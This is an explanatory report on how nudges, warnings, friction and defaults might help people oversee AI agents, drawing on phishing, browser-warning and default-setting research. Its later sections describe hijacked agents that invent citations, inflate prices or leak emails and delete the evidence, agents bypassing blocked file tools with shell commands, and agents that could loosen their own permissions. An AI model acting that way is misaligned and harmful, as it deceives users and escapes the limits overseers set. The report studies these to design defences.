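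With the permission manager alone, 15 of the 23 participants blocked 272 permissions. The share who opened the manager on a given day fell from 39% to under 10% in less than a week. Once the daily messages began, 16 participants blocked another 122 permissions, and 14 of them did so within ten minutes of a message. Five of the 16 had blocked nothing the week before.

People learned something new from the messages. All eight interviewed participants said the number in them caught their attention. One, whose phone showed 4,182, said it "felt like I'm being followed by my own phone" and deleted a weather app. People were more likely to open the permission manager when the number was higher.

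The study had no control group, so some participants might have returned to their settings anyway. The effect also weakened with repetition. People opened the permission manager after 23 of 41 first messages about a type of data, but after only 11 of 41 messages about the same type four days later. They may have already blocked what they wanted to, or stopped paying attention. Some messages came at bad times. One covered a runner's tracking app and disappeared before the runner had understood it. Almuhimedi and colleagues left open whether such messages would keep working beyond the eight days they tested.

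### Why published nudges look stronger than they are

A small study with a striking result is more likely to be published than one that found no effect. This publication bias can make a weak nudge look strong even if every published study was conducted honestly.

Suppose a message raises the share of people who back up their files from 20% to 21%. A hundred teams each test it on 250 people who see the message and 250 who don't. In groups this small, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 3.6 percentage points either way, so a team needs a difference of about 7 points to call its result statistically significant. About five teams will get a difference that large through luck. If only those five publish, the average published effect will be about 8.6 points, although the true effect is one point. If every team had tested 10,000 people per group, the significant results would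 average about 1.5 points.

The gap between academic and government trials is about as large. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomized trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for government. It compares these with trials in academic journals. On average, the academic nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points (a relative increase of 33%), while the government nudges raised it by 1.4 points (8%). The paper attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

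Some of the academic results were also wrong. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) checked the largest ones in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the top three came from one Swedish supermarket study. In that study, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands appeared to triple the organic share of banana sales, from 25% to 76%. But the study compared these sales with the previous week's, not with sales to a randomly chosen group. After their own check, DellaVigna and Linos dropped the problematic studies and lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure.

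A second dispute is about whether nudges work on average. It began with a review by Mertens and colleagues that combined 447 results and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of outcomes within them. If half of people would back up their files without a nudge, an effect of 0.43 would raise the share to about two-thirds.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same results with models that estimate how many unsuccessful trials are missing. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise a 50% rate to about 52%. The average for nudges that provide information fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and the data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1. The average for nudges that change how a choice is arranged, including defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12,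 and the evidence was inconclusive.

The overall result is less negative than the paper's title. Across all nudges, the data fitted an average effect of zero and an average effect above zero about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Effects also differed between nudges, so some may work even if the average effect is zero.

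Critics replied that such an average has no useful meaning. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), by the same three bloggers, points out that the largest food "nudge" in the review was a cafeteria serving bigger portions of pasta, after which customers ate more. Averaging this effect with that of a text message about bedtime does little to predict either one. The bloggers also find it implausible that every nudge in finance has an effect of exactly zero, as the corrected figures imply.

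Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction. Of the published results, 91% were positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. Perhaps most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, and the published results can't show which explanation is right. Even under the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges with a positive true effect average 0.26.

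That last figure is of limited help to someone designing a nudge, because they can't know beforehand whether its effect will be positive. Any set of effects spread around zero has a positive half. But the criticism weakens the claim that nudges do nothing, and the government trials, which included failures, showed a small average benefit. Other fields have similar disputes. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

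Agent developers should therefore expect an untested nudge to have an effect of a point or two. The phone messages may well have done better, but a study of 23 people with no control group is not enough to establish that.

### A hospital trains its staff against phishing

Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomized trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Everyone received one imitation email in each of eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and both came in a general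 version and a version about the email that had just fooled them.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, so training prevented about one click for every 59 emails. The email's content mattered far more. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

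The hospital also required a yearly online security course. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison could not detect a permanent benefit, but earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that knowledge from such courses fades within months.

Few employees learned much from the lessons because few looked at them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Also, only about a tenth of recipients fell for a typical email, so the rest received no lesson that month, including many who would click on a later one.

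The best result came from employees who had finished an interactive exercise. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19% lower than those of employees who had received such exercises but finished none. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because employees who finished a page of advice showed no such improvement. But the interactive exercises took more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

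### Lessons, reminders and rewards

An earlier trial found that training made people worse at resisting phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight imitation phishing emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees of a large company. Half of the employees saw an optional training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The researchers suspected that the page gave people a false sense of security.

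Their next trial, at a large Swiss company, separated the effects of the lesson and the reminder that comes with it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who made a mistake saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning that contained no lesson but warned that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. The table covers employees who entered login details at least once.

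| Response to a mistake | Entered details in two tests | Entered details in all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

This is the strongest evidence here for training right after a mistake, but the improvement depends on few people. The 7.9% in the group that got no response is ten employees, and the 0.7% in the group that got only a training page is one. The warning email worked at least as well, though it contained no training. Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefit from reminders of the threat, and that those who fall for phishing mostly lack attention rather than knowledge.

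Besides reminding employees, the email threatened compulsory training and also went to their managers, so people may have been more careful because they feared embarrassment. The trial also ended after six weeks. The researchers spaced the emails closely because earlier work had found that the effect of such exercises lasts 10 to 30 days. A reminder would therefore probably need repeating, and people can habituate to repeated messages.

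Interviews after the trial supported the earlier suspicion about a false sense of security. Some employees had mistaken the imitation emails for real attacks and thought the training page meant that the company's IT department had stopped one.

Lain and colleagues also found no observable benefit from rewards when the company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. Among employees who received neither training nor warnings, 25.6% of those promised chocolates entered their details at least once, compared with 24.9% of those promised nothing. In the groups that received training, people promised chocolates made fewer mistakes. Chance is a more likely explanation for this than training, because training only began after a first mistake and so can't explain why a reward would prevent that mistake in some groups and not in others.

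A short, inexpensive warning did reduce dangerous actions in the 15-month trial. Lain and colleagues placed it above the simulated phishing emails that some employees received, and it said that the email looked suspicious. Employees who saw the warning took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 in an equally large group without it. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. The employees didn't have to remember a lesson, because the warning was about the email in front of them. The warning also had an advantage over a real filter, because the researchers already knew which emails were fake.

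### What to expect with agents

If nudges and training work about as well on agent users as on other people, neither will fix careless approval. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A nudge that produced the 8% relative increase averaged in the government trials would raise that to 14.7%. Training that added 1.7 percentage points, as the hospital's did, would raise it to 15.3%. These are rough estimates because approving a command differs from clicking a link, but a tip on a help page or a yearly course on agent safety is unlikely to do much more. Such a tip would also compete with the hundreds of pieces of security advice users already receive.

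A timely message about something the user doesn't know is more promising. Suppose the shop owner has allowed all Python commands because she thinks of Python as one harmless tool. At the end of the week, the agent's software could show her that 340 Python commands ran without a prompt and that 12 of them contacted outside servers, with a button to narrow the rule. This could help her because she has misunderstood her own setting, though a user who already knows what she has allowed would learn nothing new.

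The phone study suggests that software should send such a message only when it has something new to report and the user isn't in the middle of a job. The message should put the setting one click away.

Large numbers can also mislead users. All 340 commands might be routine tests, and an alarmed user who deletes her rule will face hundreds more prompts, which may lead her to switch to bypass mode. The message should describe both how many commands there were and what they could reach or change. A maker testing the message should measure how many dangerous actions users stop over the following months, because a count of narrowed rules would look like success even if users later turned off every check.

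Training looks better in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programmers fixed many more silent faults after feedback on their earlier solutions. But they had agreed to take part in a study and had reason to pay attention. Volunteers in early phishing studies also learned well, sometimes spending 15 minutes on the material, while most hospital employees closed the page within seconds. Users may pay attention longer to feedback about their own projects than to a general lesson, but they would still have to read it.

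Makers could also copy the phishing tests by having an agent's software occasionally show a dangerous command that it would never run, then notify users who approve it. The results of Lain and colleagues suggest that a short notice would help as much as a full lesson. The notice would have to say plainly that the command was a test. Otherwise users might conclude, like the employees who misread the training page, that the software had stopped a real attack and would stop the next one too.

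Testing any of this requires a randomly chosen control group, because some dangerous commands are much easier to spot than others, just as some phishing emails fooled many more people than others. If later commands were easier, users would seem to have learned something even if they hadn't. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 15.3%, the trial would need about 6,700 users in each group, more than six times as many people as Anthropic hired for its whole study.

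## Warnings that interrupt, explain or slow the user down

A notice that appears after a mistake can only help with the next dangerous command, so to stop the current one, makers have to change the permission prompt itself. They can change when it appears, what it says, and whether approving is as easy as refusing. A prompt that makes the user wait, click again or type something before approving adds friction, which is extra time or effort deliberately required before a risky choice.

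Timing matters because people can't easily read a message while concentrating on something else. The Register (2016) described a study in which about 90% of people dismissed messages that interrupted them at a bad moment. The researchers recommended showing messages between tasks, such as when someone has just finished a video or arrived at a new website. Permission prompts often miss these moments because they appear whenever the agent needs permission, which may be when the shop owner is halfway through an email. The software could hold the request until she switches windows, but only if the agent has other work in the meantime.

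### A Chrome warning that people obeyed without understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's attempt to fix the certificate warning that most Chrome users clicked through. The researchers wanted users to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back. They replaced text about certificates and operating systems with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

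For a month in 2014, Google randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings.

| Text | Design | Warnings after which users turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone barely changed the share of warnings that users heeded, while the new design with a grey background raised it by 26 percentage points. Google then released the grey version to everyone. The share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain most of the gain.

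Understanding improved much less. In surveys that tested only the text, 49.2% of people who saw the new version correctly answered that ignoring the warning could let a hacker read their email, compared with 37.7% for the old version. The only other option was that their computer might get malware, so guessing would have done as well. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements as the data at risk, while 65% thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

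Google could therefore change people's behaviour without teaching them much. But it couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so it counted someone who turned back from a harmless site with an expired certificate as a success. In signal detection terms, the design may have made people more inclined to turn back without making them better at recognising danger.

That trade-off suits browsers better than agents, because someone who can't open one website can often use another, but an agent that can't run its tests can't finish fixing the code. Suppose a similar redesign made users refuse an extra 26% of all permission prompts, dangerous or not. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, users would stop two or three more dangerous actions and about 2,600 more harmless ones.

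### Making people look at the right line

A better prompt would lead users to refuse dangerous requests more often without refusing more harmless ones. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to do this by drawing attention to the one field that revealed the danger. They hired online workers to review games on websites, and the last game seemed to need new software. A dialog that looked like part of Windows named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some of the 2,277 people who saw it and "Miicr0s0ft" for the others.

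Some versions of the dialog only changed the colours around the name. Others disabled the install option until people dragged the mouse across the name, retyped it, or waited five seconds while a yellow highlight moved towards it.

| Dialog | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% |
| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the name | 68% | 55% |
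| High-contrast colours | 65% | 39% |
| Mouse drag | 56% | 36% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 60% | 31% |
| Retyping the name | 60% | 32% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real software. Retyping and the highlighted wait roughly halved installations of the fake and hardly affected those of the real one, the result an agent's maker would want. The mouse drag did better than the ordinary dialog, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

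Reading the name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 96 who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" first, 31 installed it, and 23 of those could pick out the false name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, and a prompt that gets people to read can't correct that belief.

Longer waits didn't help either. In a second experiment, a game requested access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 57% of people allowed access to the cookie and 51% to every file. A highlighted five-second wait reduced these shares to 36% and 27%, and a ten-second one to 24% and 19%. The extra five seconds reduced approval of the harmless request at least as much as approval of the dangerous one, though the groups with a wait had only about 35 people each.

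### What repetition does to forced attention

All of those people saw the dialog once. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 workers dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, usually for two and a half minutes. Then the field they had learned to ignore changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. High-contrast colours, which had worked well when people first saw the dialog, did no better, at 15%. With the designs that made people wait or do something before continuing, between about 44% and 74% followed it.

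The following year, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell by two-thirds as repetition increased. It didn't fall with the dialogs that required a mouse drag or retyping, both of which made people interact with the text itself.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) got less encouraging results in *Replication*, which reran the experiment with the original software, using only the ordinary dialog and the mouse drag.

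| Dialog | Year | Responded after 1 dialog | Responded after 20 dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2014 | 47% | 21% |
| Mouse drag | 2014 | 58% | 55% |
| Ordinary | 2019 | 28% | 15% |
| Mouse drag | 2019 | 55% | 37% |

After 20 dialogs in the replication, people who had to drag the mouse were still more than twice as likely to respond as those who didn't. But the drag no longer protected them from the effects of repetition. With about 90 people in each group, the fall from 55% to 37% is unlikely to be chance. In both years, people's only task was to answer dialogs for a few minutes, so neither result shows how the shop owner would respond after a month of work with an agent.

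Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could earn up to 50 cents by opening messages signed by the University of Bonn, but lost everything they had earned if they opened one from an unknown sender. The rate of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower among people with money at stake than among people without. This makes it more likely that Anthropic's testers were less careful than people are with their own files.

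Requiring a mouse drag made no clear difference for people who saw a risky message about half the time. It cut wrong choices by about 18 points among people who had first answered 20 safe messages. Forced attention therefore helped most when people had little reason to expect trouble, which is the usual situation with an agent.

It also takes time. People took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first mouse drag, mostly because they had to learn how it worked. With practice they took less than five seconds, which is three or four seconds longer than an ordinary dialog takes. An extra 3.5 seconds per prompt would add about 21 hours a year for a developer who answers 100 prompts a day, but 13 minutes a year for one who answers a single prompt a day.

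### Friction for millions of people

In April 2020, WhatsApp made it slower to forward messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people. Users could forward such a message to only one chat at a time instead of five, though they could repeat the steps to send it to as many chats as they liked. Later that month, WhatsApp reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70% worldwide.

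WhatsApp compared message counts before and after the change, without a control group, in the first weeks of the pandemic. It counted messages rather than harm, so the fall includes useful messages as well as false rumours. Still, 70% is a large drop for a few extra taps. WhatsApp limited the disruption to ordinary use by choosing a class of messages that software could recognise without reading them, and most messages were unaffected. An agent's maker could similarly add a step when the agent tries to send data to an address it has never contacted.

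Browser makers have measured smaller effects. Felt and colleagues report that in earlier studies, extra steps before a user could ignore a warning raised the rate of turning back by 2–15%, depending on how complicated each step was. Firefox required four clicks to get past a certificate warning, and some people in a laboratory study found this so complex that they asked to switch to another browser. Agent users who dislike an obstacle can avoid it even more easily if bypass mode is one setting away.

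User Account Control in Windows is an example of a warning that appeared too often. In Windows Vista, released in 2007, it interrupted users to confirm any action that needed administrator rights, including many changes to ordinary settings. In October 2008, Microsoft wrote on its *Engineering Windows 7* blog that people had at first seen a prompt in half of their sessions. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts, and Microsoft worried that they were responding out of habit.

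An update to Windows reduced the share of sessions with a prompt to one third, but users then approved 91% of the prompts they saw. As with Claude Code, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Most prompts appeared right after the user had chosen to do something, so many were pointless. In Windows 7, Microsoft stopped showing prompts by default when users changed Windows settings themselves.

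The prompts had one lasting benefit. They annoyed customers, so software companies rewrote their programs to cause fewer interruptions, and the number of different programs that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. This helped make computers safer, because programs that don't need an administrator's rights can do less damage.

### Warnings about a deceived agent

Li and colleagues compared three types of warning in an experiment where 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Some participants saw a single notice at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. The rest saw a dialog that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. Each person did three of nine tasks and reported whether anything had seemed unusual.

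| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The alert nearly tripled how often people noticed a problem, but they still reported nothing unusual three times out of four. They correctly described the attack even less often, 2.7% of the time with the opening notice and 17.2% with the alert.

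The paper's text says that 101, 103 and 99 people saw each warning, but its tables say 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the tables if they count tasks rather than people. With three tasks per person, the rates would come from 47 of 549 tasks, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. The 8.6% is therefore probably a share of tasks, and it comes from the group with the weakest warning. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something at least once. Li and colleagues say that random assignment produced balanced groups, but that doesn't fit the tables, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

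Every task also contained an attack, and an answer of "unsure" counted as noticing it. The experiment therefore can't show how often the warnings would have made people suspect an honest agent. The researchers knew in advance which cases to flag, as with the warning on the simulated phishing emails.

The alert helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. In one task, a hidden instruction made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter, which a careful reader can spot. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert. In another task, the agent stopped searching the web and invented its citations, which people could check by looking them up. The share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50%.

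The alert helped much less when the agent added $10 to one travel company's price. The share of people who noticed rose from 7.9% to 15% with the alert. In an email task, where the agent sent private information to the attacker and deleted the evidence, the share rose from 9.3% to 15%. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people, but the gap between the easy and hard checks is too wide to dismiss.

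Li and colleagues' data only weakly support their argument that experts scored lower because they concentrate on the quality of an agent's output and trust the process that produced it. Across all three warnings, experts noticed something in about 12% of tasks and other people in about 15%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts were also more likely to get the coding tasks, which may have been harder, although they scored lower than other people on those tasks too, at 0% against 8.1% on one and 9.1% against 13.5% on the other. It is safer to conclude that technical knowledge didn't protect the experts.

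The warnings also reassured some people who had missed the attack. Those who had seen reminders or alerts often said their trust in AI had grown, and one IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warning as proof that they were protected, much as some employees in the phishing trials thought a training page meant an attack had been blocked.

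In the group with the alert, people who missed the attacks rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed an attack rated it 3.96. A company that chose its warnings by customer satisfaction could therefore keep one that reassures users but doesn't protect them.

Of the people who had the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. They said so just after the questionnaires had told them about the attacks, and nobody checked what they did later.

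### Showing users the agent's steps

If an alert helps only when people can find the fault, developers might do better to show more of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and normally lists every step with screenshots.

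In the first study, people used the normal list. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed. Many people found the list long and repetitive.

The second study tested shorter summaries. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

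For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new view, with links to the evidence for each. Every participant judged four answers with the old view and four with the new one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new view, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new view and 3.6 with the old one.

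The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A permission prompt with a tick beside "no customer data leaves this computer" would have the same fault if the agent supplied the tick. The software around the agent could instead show the file's name and destination address, both taken from the command.

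Participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions, such as whether it had priced tickets for local residents. In the first study, several also wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was unclear, and two asked for them to be grouped into a single interruption. Grouping the questions would also reduce the number of badly timed messages.

### Choosing which prompts to slow down

As an illustration, suppose a device like the mouse drag takes the shop owner four extra seconds, worth about 5.6 cents at $50 an hour, and raises her catch rate by 22 percentage points, the mouse drag's advantage after 20 dialogs in the replication. The device is then worth using on any request where the chance of danger multiplied by the damage exceeds about 25 cents.

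A request to send the shop's customer list to an unfamiliar address passes this test easily. If one such request in a thousand is dangerous, the leak would only have to cost her $250. A routine test run might be dangerous once in 100,000 times, so it would pass only if the damage exceeded $25,000. The 22-point figure may be too high for both, because the experiment measured whether people noticed an instruction, and judging a command is harder.

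Prompts that require an extra step stay effective only if makers use them rarely. In the replication, the mouse drag lost a third of its effect within 20 dialogs, and a user who answers 100 prompts a day would see that many in a morning. A user who faced the extra step only once a day would also have less reason to look for a way around it.

The extra step should also involve the specific detail that could reveal the danger. A second box that reads "Are you sure?" adds a click and gives her no new information. Before the agent uploads the shop's configuration file, the prompt could show that the file contains passwords and enable the approve button only after she drags the mouse across the destination address. She may not understand the command, but she can see within seconds that she doesn't recognize the address.

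A user can't check a 300-line script in a few seconds, and making her wait longer before she can run it won't make it easier to read. When checking is that hard, the agent's maker has to examine the script before prompting her, or limit what the script can reach if she approves it by mistake.

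## Defaults and limits that need no decision

If a script can reach only a copy of the project, the shop owner loses very little if she approves it by mistake. But this protects her only if the limit is on, and many people never change a default, the setting that applies when they choose nothing.

### Why people keep the setting they are given

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes no effort. People also tend to read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. Finally, once a setting feels normal, giving it up feels like a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

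*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each, some people got an option unless they declined it, and others got it only if they asked for it. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, on the same scale as the nudges discussed earlier. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who got it by about 27 percentage points.

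The default clearly worked in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and made people less likely to choose it in two. The 95% confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.83, applies only to the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the width of that interval implies that a new default's effect could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.8.

The average may also be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that weak results had gone unpublished, but they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when effects vary this much. Maier and colleagues' reanalysis reduced the average for a broader group of nudges, including defaults, to an inconclusive 0.12. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

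The same paper describes an experiment on organ donation. When donating was the default, 82% of people agreed to it, compared with 79% when they had to choose without a default and 42% when the default was not to donate. An agent that made new users choose between a sandbox and full access might therefore protect almost as many people as one that started in a sandbox, provided the users understood the question.

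Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained raters judge why each default might have worked. Defaults had larger effects where people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much.

### Sign-in protection that people didn't have to turn on

In October, Fortune (2021) reported that Google would turn on two-step verification, its name for two-factor authentication, for 150 million accounts by the end of the year without waiting for their owners to do it. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) announced that Google had done so and had also required it of more than two million YouTube creators. It reported that compromised accounts among all these users had fallen by 50%.

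That figure is unusual because it measures harm as well as settings, but it is hard to interpret. Kim calls it a decrease, which suggests a comparison over time, while 9to5Google quotes Google as saying "compared to those not enrolled". If Google did compare enrolled accounts with the rest, some of the gap may come from differences between the accounts, because Google chose which ones to enrol. According to Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half*, the company didn't disclose how many accounts had been compromised.

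Microsoft has turned on similar protection for new organisations since October 2019. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that by May 2022 it covered more than 30 million organisations, which suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. This too compares different customers, and new organisations may be smaller than old ones and have less worth stealing, so the default may not account for the whole 80%.

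The evidence that customers keep the setting is stronger. Microsoft enabled it for 20 million customers with free accounts, and 94% left it on. One likely reason is that it seldom interrupts people's work. Administrators have to give a second proof of identity at every sign-in, but other employees need one only when a factor such as their location, device or task calls for it.

Ready-made phishing kits let even unskilled criminals get past the second step and take over accounts, according to findings from the security firm Proofpoint reprinted in Arabian Reseller. A fake login page can do this by passing the victim's code to the real site as she types it. Google's 50% figure dates from early 2022, so it can't be used to judge how well the second step works against today's kits.

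### A default that became harder to override

Macros, the small programs inside Office documents, were for years a common way to infect computers. Office had blocked them in files from the internet since 2016, but users could enable them with one click on a yellow warning, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Temporary Rollback of Macro Blocking Feature*. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the one-click option. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the new procedure, in which a user has to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

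Macros were therefore blocked by default both before and after Microsoft's change, which altered how much effort it took to override the block. The case provides some of the evidence on effort that the pooled studies lack.

Attackers reacted before most users had the new version. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that their use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft began the main rollout only on 27 July, after a preview in April. Many attackers seem to have moved on because of the announcement alone, though Microsoft had also restricted an older kind of Excel macro in January. The drop continued in 2023, when IBM found 93% less spam carrying documents with macros than a year earlier.

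While macro attachments declined, Proofpoint saw campaigns using container files (such as ZIP-like archives and disk images) and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175%. Windows marks a downloaded file as coming from the internet, and Office relies on that mark to block macros, but a document inside a container may not carry it. The security firm Sophos also saw this shift. According to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, the new methods still led to infections, including ransomware. BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat* reports that by 2025 malicious links had overtaken attachments and were mostly used to steal passwords.

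The change nearly eliminated macros as a method of attack. But these figures all count emails or campaigns, not infected computers, so harm to users may have fallen much less than attackers' use of macros.

### Permissions that expire

A default can also withdraw access that nobody uses. Android resets the permissions of apps that their owner hasn't opened for a few months, so a forgotten game loses its access to the camera without the owner having to remember it. In a similar clean-up of its own systems, Microsoft removed 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive customer environments, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). The figures don't show how many break-ins the clean-up prevented or whether attackers turned to apps still in use.

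Agents also accumulate access that users have forgotten about. Michael and Roesner found that a new session in Cowork started without earlier permissions, but reopening an old session restored all its earlier access. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. An agent could drop its access to a mailbox after 30 days without using it. The shop owner would notice only if she wanted the agent to read her email again.

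### Where coding agents start

Zhong and colleagues compared the starting settings of six coding agents. The middle columns show what each agent's own file tools can do.

| Agent | Changing project files | Changing files elsewhere | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts | Prompts | Off |
| Codex | Allowed | Blocked | On |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On |
| Gemini CLI | Prompts | Blocked | Off |
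| Copilot in VS Code | Prompts | Blocked | Off |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Prompts | None |

Claude Code now uses an automatic reviewer by default instead of most prompts, and its sandbox remains a separate setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex and Cursor prompt the user to rerun it outside.

The sandbox matters more than the middle columns suggest, because an agent that is blocked from changing a file with one tool can often change it with a shell command. For example, if its deletion tool refuses to remove a file, it can run "rm". This gap was a factor in 77 of the 290 reports of misused files. As with macros, blocking one method leaves others open, but here no attacker is needed, because the agent may use them just to finish its job. A sandbox blocks more of these methods because it restricts what any command can reach.

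There is little evidence on what happens when an agent's default changes. The closest figures come from Anthropic, which found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But those sessions predate the default change on 14 August, and people who had picked auto mode may have been doing different work.

A maker could learn more by randomly assigning new users to start with the sandbox on or off, then counting how many in each group lose files. Suppose 1% of users would lose files in a year without the sandbox, and the sandbox halved that share. About 4,700 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably, a small number for a product with millions of users.

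### Making mistakes cheap

Limits on access work best when they don't interfere with routine tasks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help run scientific computations. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without approval, but they always need it to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Otherwise, an agent could loosen its own permissions by editing its configuration.

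Read-only access prevents deletions but not leaks, so an agent that reads private files also needs limits on where it can send them. A separate account reduces what the agent can leak. The shop owner could give the agent its own mailbox and forward only suppliers' orders to it. An instruction hidden in one of those emails might make the agent leak the orders, but not the messages from her bank.

A spending cap works the same way for money. If the agent's card has a monthly limit of $200 instead of $5,000, the most she can lose in a month falls by 96%, whether or not she reads any prompts. The bank has to enforce the cap, because an instruction to spend no more than $200 could drop out of the agent's working text, as Yue's instruction to wait probably did.

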